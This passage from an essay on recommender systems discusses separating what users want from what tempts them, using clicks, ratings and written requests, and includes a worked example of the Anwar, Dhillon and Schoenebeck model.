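Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine behaviour with ratings instead. They give each item an enrichment value u, which is what the user genuinely wants, and a temptation value v. Users choose items by one weighted average of u and v and rate them by another. The crucial assumption is that u gets more weight in ratings than in choices, because people reflect more when they rate.

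Suppose enrichment has a weight of 25% in choices and 75% in ratings. A user who would otherwise gamble online receives one recommendation and either follows it or gambles, depending on which has the higher choice score.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
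| Online gambling | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

A system that goes by ratings recommends the lecture, which is less tempting than gambling, so the user gambles and gets an enrichment of 1. A system that goes by clicks recommends the cat video, which yields 2. The best recommendation is the popular science show, which is just tempting enough to beat gambling and yields 5. To help the user, a system therefore needs information about the ordering the user acts on as well as the one the user endorses.

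The same reasoning can favour recommending something dull. If a student would otherwise revise for an exam, a tempting video does harm, while a lecture they will ignore leaves them free to work.

In simulations, Anwar and colleagues found that their method did better than using clicks or ratings alone. They also tested it with real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but they had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation had no influence on the ratings.

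Suppose we swap the two columns of values, so that the lecture has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8, and so on for the others, and let enrichment count for 75% in choices and 25% in ratings. All the choice and rating scores stay the same. The data therefore fit a user who really wants cat videos and rates lectures highly to seem serious just as well as one who really wants lectures. Only the assumption that ratings are more reflective than choices rules out the user who wants cat videos.

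### Telling the system what to serve

A more direct approach is to let people say what a system should do. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets users steer a recommender system in ordinary language, and ChatGPT's standing instructions give them similar control over an assistant. A written request can express things that a click or a rating of one item cannot, such as a wish for "good arguments from people I disagree with, even if I usually scroll past them". Someone who writes this is stating a principle and warning the system that their behaviour will look like evidence against it.

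None of the experiments and audits described above has recovered a principle that people hold but seldom act on. In the simulations by Agarwal and colleagues and by Anwar and colleagues, the hidden preferences came from the researchers' model or estimates, so the results show that the methods can work if people are like the model. In the Twitter audit, people reported which tweets they wanted to see but were not asked which of their wishes should govern the feed. Epstein and colleagues measured people's general values, but the accounts people followed and the posts they liked also reflected those values, so on average people were acting on them.

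A user who writes a request states her principle, so the system doesn't have to discover it. It is harder to know what the system should do if she then keeps scrolling past the opposing arguments she asked for. She may endorse the request but fail to live up to it, or she may have written it because it sounded open-minded. If the system gradually adjusts to her scrolling, it will drop the posts the request was meant to protect, but if it ignores her scrolling, it may keep following a principle she has given up. It could ask her from time to time whether the request still stands, preferably while showing her how often she has skipped the results, as Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people where their choices broke the rules they had accepted.
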